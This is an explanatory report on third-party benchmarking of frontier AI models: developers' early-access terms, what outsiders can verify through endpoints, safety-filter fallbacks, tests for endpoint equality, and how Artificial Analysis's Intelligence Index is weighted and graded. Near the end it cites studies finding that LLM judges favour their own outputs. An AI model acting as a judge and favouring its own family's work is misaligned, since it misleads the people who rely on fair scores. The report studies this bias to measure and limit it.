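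Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reported that Google's own launch figures included the score of 59, so Google seems to have known the result by the time it announced the model. The score was independent in that Artificial Analysis ran the tests, but readers who doubted it couldn't open an account and try the same questions. That problem ended within two days for GPT-5.5 but lasted as long as Google kept Carbon restricted.

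### Terms at Epoch AI and ARC Prize

Epoch AI has mostly waited until models are public, so it hasn't needed an invitation from developers and has tested models that customers can use. According to *What is Epoch*, its undated description of itself, it evaluates publicly available models and was still considering whether to test models for developers before release. It may have decided since.

Epoch AI tests models with settings close to what a customer would get. It leaves each model's temperature at the default for its programming interface and adds no system prompt, the standing instructions that usually precede a conversation. It also publishes the code that defines several of its tests, so anyone with the questions and an account can repeat those runs fairly closely, although most of the FrontierMath questions are secret.

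ARC Prize tests some models before release, on its usual condition that the developer does not keep the questions. When it introduced its verified results, ARC Prize explained that it treats a score as official only if it ran the test itself on hidden tasks. A developer that expects a poor result could refuse these conditions, but it would then have no official score.

ARC Prize also has the clearest rule on publication. It commits to publishing within 30 days of a model's release, which prevents a developer from asking the foundation to drop a disappointing score. The rule leaves open what happens if the developer never releases the tested version.

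The table compares the three organizations' terms. "Unclear" means that their public descriptions don't settle the point.

| | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Yes, for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among others | Was considering it | Yes, for some models |
| Who asks | Unclear | Epoch AI chooses among public models | Unclear |
| Who pays for usage | A mix, with no breakdown | Unclear | ARC Prize caps its spending at $10,000 per run |
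| When results appear | On launch day in the cases above | After release | Within 30 days of release |
| Whether the developer sees results first | Apparently, in some cases | Unclear | Unclear |
| Whether an unfavorable result can stay private | Unclear | Epoch AI is free to publish | No, once the developer releases the model |

It is particularly unclear what Artificial Analysis pays for access to models. When the Latent Space host suggested that the company received no discounts from developers, the reply was that "there is a mix", and the conversation moved on to private endpoints. Based on the costs that the company published for GPT-5.5, running its index once at each of the low, medium and "xhigh" efforts would cost about $5,000 in total at list prices.

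The launch articles on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 don't say who paid for the tests, who proposed the early access or how long it lasted. They also don't say whether the developer saw the scores before publication or could have blocked them. Publication on launch day suggests an embargo (an agreement to hold results until a set time), but the articles don't mention one.

The length of access affects what an evaluator can do. Safety testers sometimes get several weeks. METR, for example, received GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An evaluator with only two days could run a fixed set of questions but would have little time to investigate a strange result or ask whether a server fault had caused it.

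### Does early access make evaluators dependent?

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's results can refuse it access to the next model. The evaluator would then miss launch day, when public interest is greatest, while a rival with access could publish at once. The evaluator therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody makes a threat. It might test at the developer's recommended settings, lead with a flattering result or put a bad one further down the page. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because they can't compare the published article with the one the evaluator would have written without the pressure.

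Artificial Analysis also has commercial ties to the companies it tests. It does private benchmarking for AI developers and has advertised a service to support launches (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Its founders say no one pays to appear on the public website.

Some evidence suggests that the company doesn't suppress bad news. Its launch-day article on GPT-5.5 reported a hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one) of 86% on its knowledge test, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its article on Fable 5 reported that running Humanity's Last Exam on the model cost about $2,200, more than on any earlier model, and disclosed how often Anthropic's safeguards had redirected questions. Anthropic still gave the company early access to Fable 5.1 less than three months later, and the headline of the company's article on that model said it cost 20% more per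 task than its predecessor.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all of these models came first on the index. A developer can easily tolerate criticism of hallucinations in an article whose headline calls its model the best in the world. A better test would be whether a developer gives evaluators access to its next model before release after a launch-day article reports that the previous one did badly.

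The founders answer the charge of dependence by saying that developers want the rules enforced against one another. Each developer wants to be sure that its rivals can't manipulate the index, which Hill-Smith says is why none has objected to the mystery shopper policy. The argument is convincing for cheating that helps one company at the expense of the others, such as serving testers a special model. It is less convincing where developers' interests coincide. For instance, they might all prefer evaluators to report results at the highest reasoning effort, or to say little about refusals.

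Developers that refuse access also lose an independent score that would make their launch announcement more persuasive. A developer that had quoted the Intelligence Index for one model would invite questions by leaving it out for the next. This helps well-known evaluators keep their access much more than it helps new ones, because few buyers would notice if an obscure benchmark were missing. The creator of an obscure benchmark is also less likely to receive free credits.

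An evaluator doesn't need permission to test a released model. It can open an account, pay the normal price and publish what it finds. If a developer refuses early access, the evaluator would have to publish later and may lose some free credits, but it could still get the result. One run of the index costs about $4,000, which is manageable for a company with more than 20 employees but would be a serious expense for a small academic group that wanted to cover every launch.

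It is hard to measure how long a refusal of early access would delay an evaluator, because few launches without such access are well documented. Other delays give some idea. Without early access to GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis would have had to wait a day or two for the programming interface to open before running its tests. Cameron said in the June talk that the company was still finishing its coding-agent tests of Claude Opus 4.8 about a week after the model's release, although the model was already at the top of the Intelligence Index by then. A delay of a few days doesn't necessarily mean an evaluator's results get much less attention. The Decoder added Artificial Analysis's GPT-5.5 results to its launch story two days after the announcement.

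Independent evaluators can wait far longer when a developer announces a score before releasing the model. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score nearly four months before anyone outside the company could check it on a commercially available model.

Evaluators can't buy access to a model that the developer won't sell to them. In October, Artificial Analysis could have bought access to Gemini 4 Carbon only if it had qualified for Google's program for cyber defenders. Anthropic likewise offers Claude Mythos 5 only to selected organizations. If developers restrict more of their strongest models this way, evaluators will need the developers' permission to produce the scores that matter most.

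## What can outsiders not check without the weights?

Outsiders can run most capability benchmarks through a public endpoint, without the weights. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Artificial Analysis ran all of v4.1 of its Intelligence Index at all five levels of reasoning effort. The model scored 58 at low effort and 66 at maximum effort, where it wrote 11 times as much text as at low effort. Developers' own documents also include outsiders' results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes a coding score that the software company Cursor measured and a document-reading score that Surge AI measured.

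The public therefore has more than the developer's word for some of what a closed model can do, but not for all of it. In the summary table of Anthropic's report, 15 of the 26 lines have a score for Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, but not for Fable 5. Outsiders could run Fable 5 on most of those 15 tests, and because the two models have the same weights, the results should be similar wherever Fable 5's safety filters don't interfere. But nobody without an invitation can check the Mythos 5 scores directly.

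### Restricted, withdrawn and retired models

Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 because of its skill at attacking software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a known Windows flaw. The public can't repeat that test. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers and partners. By September, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5.1, which was also closed to the public, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests.

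*Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes slightly too far in concluding that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos 5 independently. Anthropic credits Artificial Analysis with measuring the model's score of 28.6% on CritPt, a physics test, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber abilities. Both evaluations depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

Companies never release some versions of their models. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version of its new model, trained to answer without refusing so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. OpenAI never gave customers the version of o3 that it announced in December 2024. Outsiders can check a proof or program that an internal model produces, but they can't tell how many attempts failed or how much help the model had.

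Safety filters also keep outsiders from testing some capabilities of a released model. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from only its compiled version and documentation. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many attempts it had. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5 because the model's filters block this kind of work. An outsider who ran the test on Fable 5 would be measuring the filters, or the weaker model that takes over when they trigger.

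A developer can also withdraw a model after evaluators have tested it. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had barred all foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could comply only by turning them off for everyone. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's filters. It argued that the flaws found with this method were minor and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Outsiders couldn't test this argument while Fable 5 was offline.

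Retiring a model has the same effect more slowly, and it can affect developers too. DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its main LLM judge. By June 2026 that model was no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead. DRACO's creators had found that changing the judge could shift scores by 10 to 25 percentage points, although the models' ranking stayed the same. Anthropic therefore warned against comparing its scores with the original ones. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight judge can keep using it.

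### What the endpoint won't do

Some of the developer's tests exceed the public endpoint's limits. Anthropic says outsiders can't reproduce its no-tools score on Humanity's Last Exam because some questions take longer than the endpoint's one-hour limit. They also can't reproduce its results on the longest version of GraphWalks, a test of finding paths through a large network, because the problems exceed the limit of one million tokens.

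Cost is the main obstacle to checking scores from teams of agents. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A single Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0%, while a lead agent that could create unlimited helpers scored 93.3%. Anthropic describes these harnesses in words, so an outsider could build something similar. But even the single agent could use up to 10 million tokens per question. At Fable 5's list price of $10 per million input tokens, a question that used them all would cost at least $100, and 1,266 such questions more than $126,000. Most questions need fewer tokens, and repeated text costs a tenth as much, but the bill could still easily exceed the $10,000 that ARC Prize allows for a run.

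Many endpoints also hide the model's reasoning, which makes it hard for an evaluator to tell whether the model worked out an answer, guessed it or remembered it. Artificial Analysis's Openness Index grades access to models from 0 to 3. In its 2025 specification, Grok 4 Heavy got 0 because it had no public API. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro got 1 because their APIs showed only part of the model's output, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 2 because its API showed everything. Open-weight models got 3.

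Hidden reasoning complicates testing on multi-step tasks, because evaluators can carry the reasoning from one step to the next only with features that the developer provides. OpenAI argued in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol would beat Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 if ARC Prize used OpenAI's latest interface and two additional settings. The Decoder reported that François Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different developers might make the comparison less equal, but thought this acceptable if evaluators reported the settings and the cost.

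Testing through an endpoint also means giving the questions to the developer. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, saying it needed them to study attempts to get around the filters. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. With the weights, it could have run them on its own computers without sharing the questions.

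### Training data

An outsider cannot rule out contamination without searching the training data for the test questions. Anthropic describes the data for Fable 5 only as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also lists the model's size, architecture and training methods as undisclosed.

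Claude Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder reported a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that mixed its rules in an unusual way. According to Ning, this pattern would fit training on similar games, but Witness can't identify the data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that Opus 5 might still have become better at reasoning in general.

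Evaluators can avoid the problem by using questions written after the training data was collected. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in March, after the company had gathered almost all of the model's data. Outsiders can confirm the exam date, but they have to trust Anthropic about when it collected the data. ARC Prize instead compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks. If the gap between the two scores narrows over time, models may have been exposed to the semi-private tasks.

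Outsiders couldn't check the training data with the weights either, because the weights don't contain a readable copy of it. On the Openness Index, the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek v3.2 score 0 for data disclosure, the same as GPT-5. OLMo 3 gets full marks because its developer released everything needed to repeat the training.

### Whose answers does the score count?

Fable 5's published scores include answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which can take over when a filter flags a request. Through the programming interface, Fable 5 refuses a flagged request unless the evaluator has turned on this fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, switches models automatically. It records the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators have to search the logs to find out which model answered.

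How often the switch happens depends on the test. It affected 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, but Anthropic recorded it in 20.9% of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

If f is the share of questions that the fallback model answers, the published score is:

score = (1 − f) × Fable 5's accuracy on its questions + f × Opus 4.8's accuracy on the others

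On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering the 9% of questions (f) that the filters kept from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 could have contributed 0 to 9 points to that score, and Fable 5 could have earned 0 to 9 points on the same questions, so Fable 5's unfiltered score could be anywhere from 44% to 62%. Anthropic's 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools falls within that range, so the independent run neither confirms nor contradicts it, even before allowing for differences in setup.

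The effect can be large on the affected tasks even when it looks small overall. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5, and a switch occurred in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. If the models did equally well in the other attempts, Fable 5 scored about 18 points lower in the attempts with a switch.

Evaluators can also give a separate score for the tasks that Fable 5 finished on its own. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With the diverted tasks included, Fable 5's pass rate was 22.0%. The separate score is a better measure of the model's ability, although it leaves out whole subjects. The combined score is more useful to a customer whose work triggers the filters about as often as the test does.

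A filter can change while the model's name stays the same. At launch, Anthropic's safeguard against helping rivals develop AI altered Fable 5's abilities while the model was running. By June 11, two days later, Anthropic had replaced that safeguard with a switch to an Opus model. Fable 5 later returned from its suspension with stricter filters. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reported that the returned model scored about 10 points lower on the Apex Sway benchmark than it had in June. Fallbacks are no longer limited to the Fable models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does.

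### The missing reference copy

An evaluator with the weights can run its own copy of a model and check whether commercial endpoints perform as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the Endpoint Accuracy Index on August 4 to do this for open-weight models that many companies host. These companies may cut off long answers, make programming mistakes or compress the weights to save money, and customers see only the answers.

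For each model, Artificial Analysis sets up a reference deployment. It downloads the official weights, runs them at the numerical precision that the developer recommends and publishes the commands it used. It then gives the reference deployment and every commercial endpoint the same three tests:

| Ability | Test | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | BFCL-500 | 500 | 3 |
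| Scientific reasoning | HLE-250, from Humanity's Last Exam | 250 | 10 |
| Recall from long documents | AA-LCR-25 | 25 | 10 |

Each endpoint runs at its highest reasoning effort and its longest permitted output. Artificial Analysis divides the endpoint's score on each test by the reference deployment's score and averages the three ratios with equal weight:

index = 100% × (a₁/r₁ + a₂/r₂ + a₃/r₃) / 3

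Here each a is the endpoint's accuracy on one test, and r is the reference deployment's accuracy on the same test. An index of 100% means the endpoint performed as well as the reference deployment.

Scores vary between repeats, so a ratio slightly below 100% may be due to chance. To allow for this, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* uses a 95% confidence interval that combines the uncertainty in both sets of runs, and counts an endpoint as "at reference parity" if the interval includes 100%. More repeats make the interval much narrower. A standard 95% interval for the average of three repeats extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction, while for ten repeats it extends only about 0.7. Parity means that the test found no clear difference, and an endpoint with erratic results can reach it more easily than a consistent one.

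The first results included large gaps. On the tool test, the reference deployment of gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, while some commercial endpoints scored 22%, or 59% of the reference result. If one of those endpoints matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be about 86%. On HLE-250, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the strictest output limits scored half the reference result or less because they cut the model off while it was still reasoning. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints were at parity with the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it.

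An earlier comparison shows how a reference can expose a fault. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis's tests of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics exam. Most hosts had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%. A Microsoft employee traced the problem to old software that ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used medium. Microsoft fixed it, and within days Azure also scored 93.3%. Artificial Analysis now uses the index to screen hosts, and on its page for GLM-5.3-Flash it compares the cost and speed only of endpoints with an index of at least 90%.

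No outsider can check a closed model's endpoint against the original weights, because only the developer and its hosting partners have them. An evaluator could compare a partner's endpoint with the developer's own, but it would have to treat the developer's endpoint as the reference, which would score 100% by definition. If the developer compressed the model a month after launch, the reference would get worse along with the product.

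### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

Outsiders can still test whether two endpoints behave differently, even if they don't know what either one is running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only the endpoints' answers. A language model usually gives varying answers to the same prompt, so the tester sends the same prompts to both endpoints many times and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

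The most effective version compares answers token by token and counts the positions where they match. If S is the average number of matches between two answers to the same prompt, the difference between endpoints A and B is:

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

Suppose two answers from the same endpoint match in 20 positions on average, but an answer from A and one from B match in only 14. D is then 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If both endpoints ran the same model, D would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 12 or more, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

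With about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It almost always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but it was less reliable within one family, detecting a swap between two sizes of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

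Without published weights, a tester can still check whether a closed model's endpoint has changed by comparing its answers with earlier ones. The same test can compare a reseller's answers with the developer's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three unofficial resellers. At one, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini's and GPT-5's were distinguishable from OpenAI's own on both a mathematics and a science test. According to the paper, finding no difference doesn't prove that a reseller is honest, because the comparison covers only the sampled questions.

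The same method could strengthen Artificial Analysis's mystery shopper policy. An evaluator could save answers from the private endpoint and compare them with answers bought through a hidden account after launch. This might reveal a substitution that moved the index score by less than a point. But it would also flag harmless changes, such as a new default instruction, and a difference in wording is weak evidence of a difference in quality. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a coding test, D explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between them.

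The test can't show that either endpoint runs the model whose scores appear in the developer's launch table. If the developer tested one model and sold another, the private endpoint, the public endpoint and the hidden account could all serve the second model and pass. In principle, a developer could prove cryptographically that particular weights produced an answer without revealing those weights. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model, far too slow for large language models.

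### Levels of access

Researchers were already arguing in early 2024 that outsiders needed more than an endpoint. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four main levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Run test sets and look for harmful prompts by hand |
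| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Use those probabilities to find weaknesses |
| White-box | The weights and everything the model computes | Study its internal workings, retrain it and search for weaknesses automatically |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Check how the developer built and tested the model |

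Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only a model's answers will miss rare failures because there are too many possible inputs to test. Auditors also can't examine a model separately from its filters, a difficulty evaluators had with Fable 5 two years later. And a model may have abilities that it doesn't normally show but that a little retraining would bring out.

Most of these arguments concern audits for harm and are much weaker for ordinary capability scores. Running a test set requires only black-box access, as Casper and colleagues' own comparison of methods shows. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works with any kind of model and lets auditors test the system as people use it. An auditor who studied the bare weights of Mythos 5 would learn more about what the model can do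 but less about what a Fable 5 customer receives.

Developers can also give outsiders more access without publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run any procedure on a model without being able to copy it. A trusted evaluator could use this access to build the missing reference for a closed model, if it could confirm that the developer had supplied the same weights customers use. Outside-the-box access, which covers information about a model rather than the model itself, has grown in some cases. For example, METR has seen internal evidence from Anthropic.

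### What open weights don't solve

A developer that publishes its weights can still publish flattering scores, because it has as much freedom in running its own tests as the developer of a closed model. Errors in its launch table can stand until someone repeats the tests. Sometimes the weights aren't available at launch. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, noted that Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only through its own services and promised to release the weights in two weeks. Until then, outsiders could test it only as they would a closed model.

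Large open-weight models are also difficult to run. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Artificial Analysis runs a version that stores most of them in one byte each, so the weights alone take up roughly 750 gigabytes. Each of its first three reference deployments used eight Nvidia B200 chips. A university group could rent such a machine for a short test, but keeping one for every new model would be expensive. Published weights also don't help anyone check the strongest models, which are closed. Open-weight models trail the best of these by a wider margin on v5.0 of the Intelligence Index than on earlier versions.

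Many evaluators therefore test open-weight models, like closed ones, through someone else's endpoint. ARC Prize uses a public host when the developer doesn't offer its own. Third-party hosting adds a source of error that is less common with closed models, whose developers usually run the endpoint themselves and know how to configure it. If a host cuts off long answers or mishandles tools, the model can score lower than it should, and the evaluator may not notice until someone compares the host with a reference deployment.

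## How does Artificial Analysis turn nine tests into one number?

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's results on nine tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. The current version, v5.0.1, dates from November 2026. It differs from v5.0, launched in October, only in how a physics test is graded, so the v5.0 scores quoted below should be close to the current ones.

Artificial Analysis divides the tests into four categories, each worth 25% of the index:

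| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Checklists and head-to-head comparisons by a panel of LLM judges |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Software checks |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | LLM judge; the answer must meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Software tests, plus a checklist applied by an LLM judge |
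| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Software tests; all must pass |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Software tests; all must pass |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | Grading server run by the test's creators |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers | 3,000 | 1 | LLM judge |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | LLM judge with an answer key |

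### What earns points

AA-Briefcase, the company's business-project test, has four scenarios. Each follows a project over several weeks and comes with thousands of files, such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The model has to produce finished documents without internet access and without asking questions. It does each task separately, and later tasks can come with a standard version of the earlier work so that an early mistake doesn't affect the rest of the project.

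Several tests give no credit for work that is nearly right. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half the tasks. FrontierCode gives partial credit on minor criteria, but a change to a program scores zero if it fails any check that the program's maintainers would require before accepting it. The change also scores zero if a scan of the model's work shows that the model looked up the solution.

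The physics test, CritPt v2, has 70 problems, but only 40 count toward the index. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The remaining problems separate strong models better but produce lower scores. A model that solved all 30 of the removed problems and eight of the remaining 40 would get 54% on the full test but 20% in the index.

HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Of its 1,000 questions, 272 include an image. A model that can't read images gets only the text of those questions, and Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. This could lower its index score by up to 2.7 points.

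AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test, contributes two results, which together penalize guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the rest unanswered and earns 11 points, 6 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding false answers. The second guesses on the rest, which raises its accuracy to 65% but makes the remaining 35% of its answers false. It earns 6.5 points for accuracy and none for avoiding false answers.

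### The weighted sum

Because AA-Omniscience supplies two results, the index has ten terms:

index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀)

Each s is a result between 0 and 1, and each w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. An extra percentage point on FrontierCode adds 0.15 points to the index, and one on GDP.pdf adds 0.05.

Individual tasks differ much more in their influence because some of the smallest tests have large weights. Solving one CritPt problem in all five attempts is worth 0.25 points, as much as 25 questions on HLE-Diamond.

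Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, has calculated category scores under v5.0 from the test results that Artificial Analysis publishes. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in Knowledge Work, 18.9 in Coding, 13.0 in Science and 31.7 in General. Each category score is itself a weighted average. The one for Coding, for example, is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench 4.0. Since the four categories count equally, the total is:

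(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05

Artificial Analysis gives the model 26.0. The match won't always be this close, because the company freezes one input, the AA-Briefcase rating, when it adds a model to the index. The rating on its website can keep changing. Raschka therefore copies the official total and uses the category scores only to compare a model's strengths.

### How a rating becomes points

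Eight of the nine tests produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a kind of score that comes from chess. Elo ratings summarize the results of many head-to-head contests, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. On the usual scale, if A's rating is d points higher than B's, then:

A's expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with an 85-point lead should win about 62% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Ratings have no natural zero, so Artificial Analysis sets the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to 1000 and rates every other model relative to it.

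The AA-Briefcase rating combines three kinds of contest. In two of them, an LLM judge compares two models' work on the same task and picks the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation. In the third, a judge checks each model's work against a list of pass-or-fail requirements, and software converts the results into artificial matches between models so they can count toward the same rating.

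To put the rating into the index, Artificial Analysis converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

s = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1000, so it gets 0.25, which is worth 3.75 index points at the 15% weight. A lead of 85 Elo adds about 0.64 points, and a full point takes 133 Elo. In July, when Claude Opus 5 came out, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase by 146 Elo. Under today's formula, that lead would be worth 1.1 points.

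The company chose the limits of 500 and 2500 and may change them as models improve. These limits determine how much a given lead adds to the index. If the range were 1,000 Elo wide instead of 2,000, leads within it would count twice as much, even though the test's official weight would still be 15%.

Freezing a model's Elo rating prevents its index score from falling just because a rival releases a better model. Elo ratings can change whenever new opponents arrive, whereas a model's percentage on a test depends only on its own answers.

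The current version of the test also allows for judges' mistakes. It uses a statistical model called Crowd-BT, in which a judge identifies the better work with probability q. If p is the chance that A's work is better, then:

chance that the judge picks A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Suppose A wins 62% of its comparisons. If the judges were always right, A's lead would be 85 Elo. If they were right 90% of the time, some of A's losses would be errors, so A's true win rate, p, would be 65%, and its estimated lead would grow to about 107 Elo. The same votes would then add 0.8 points to A's lead on the index instead of 0.64. According to Artificial Analysis, the change to this method shifted the ratings but largely preserved the models' order.

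### The common settings

Artificial Analysis runs all models in the same harness on any given test. AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode run in Stirrup, the company's own open-source harness, and the two Terminal-Bench tests run in mini-swe-agent. On the science version of Terminal-Bench, a model can take up to 1,000 steps. Mini-swe-agent always gives the model the full record of its work instead of condensing it, unlike the adapter that helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

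For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts each document's text itself and sends page images to models that can read them. Surge AI, which created the test, instead uses developers' document-upload features. Artificial Analysis avoids these features because they are part of a developer's product and can change independently of the model. It also uses a different judge, so its GDP.pdf scores aren't comparable with Surge AI's.

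Artificial Analysis sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value. Models that answer directly can output up to 16,384 tokens, and reasoning models can output as many as their developer permits. The company's phrase "identical conditions" therefore means that it applies the same rules to every model, though the temperature and token limit can differ.

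If a request still fails after 30 retries, someone at Artificial Analysis reviews it, and the company doesn't publish results affected by persistent faults. But when a closed model's endpoints refuse to answer questions, the model's score can fall. Artificial Analysis calls this effect "not material", which is probably true of most models. In June, however, Fable 5's filters blocked 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and a model that refused that share of a test with a 10% weight could lose up to 0.9 points. The Fable models' published scores avoid most of this loss because of the fallback to Opus.

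### Who grades the work?

Artificial Analysis uses two panels of three models each on AA-Briefcase to limit judges' bias toward their own model families. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judge the checklists. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge the head-to-head comparisons.

The company assigns each decision to one of the three judges instead of having them vote together, and it divides the decisions evenly among them. The same judge always applies a given checklist item. A biased judge can still decide individual comparisons, but only a third of them.

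How much the panel helps depends on which models are competing. Suppose each judge picks its own family's work 60% of the time when two submissions are equally good. If an Anthropic model were the only judge, Claude would win 60% of such comparisons against a DeepSeek model, a lead of 70 Elo or about 0.5 index points. With the panel, Claude would win 53%, a lead of 23 Elo or 0.17 points. Against an OpenAI model, the Anthropic and OpenAI judges' biases would cancel out. The panel would therefore remove the bias in comparisons among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only reduce their advantage over other developers' models.

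There is evidence for such a bias, but most of it comes from older models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. They considered their data too limited to settle the question. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that when they trained models to recognize their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries also grew. Both studies tested whether a model favors its own text, not whether it favors text from its whole family.

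Panels grade only AA-Briefcase. GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the only judge, and FrontierCode uses GPT-6 Luna. By weight, 45% of the index depends at least partly on a single OpenAI judge, 15% on the panels, and 40% on software checks or CritPt's grading server.

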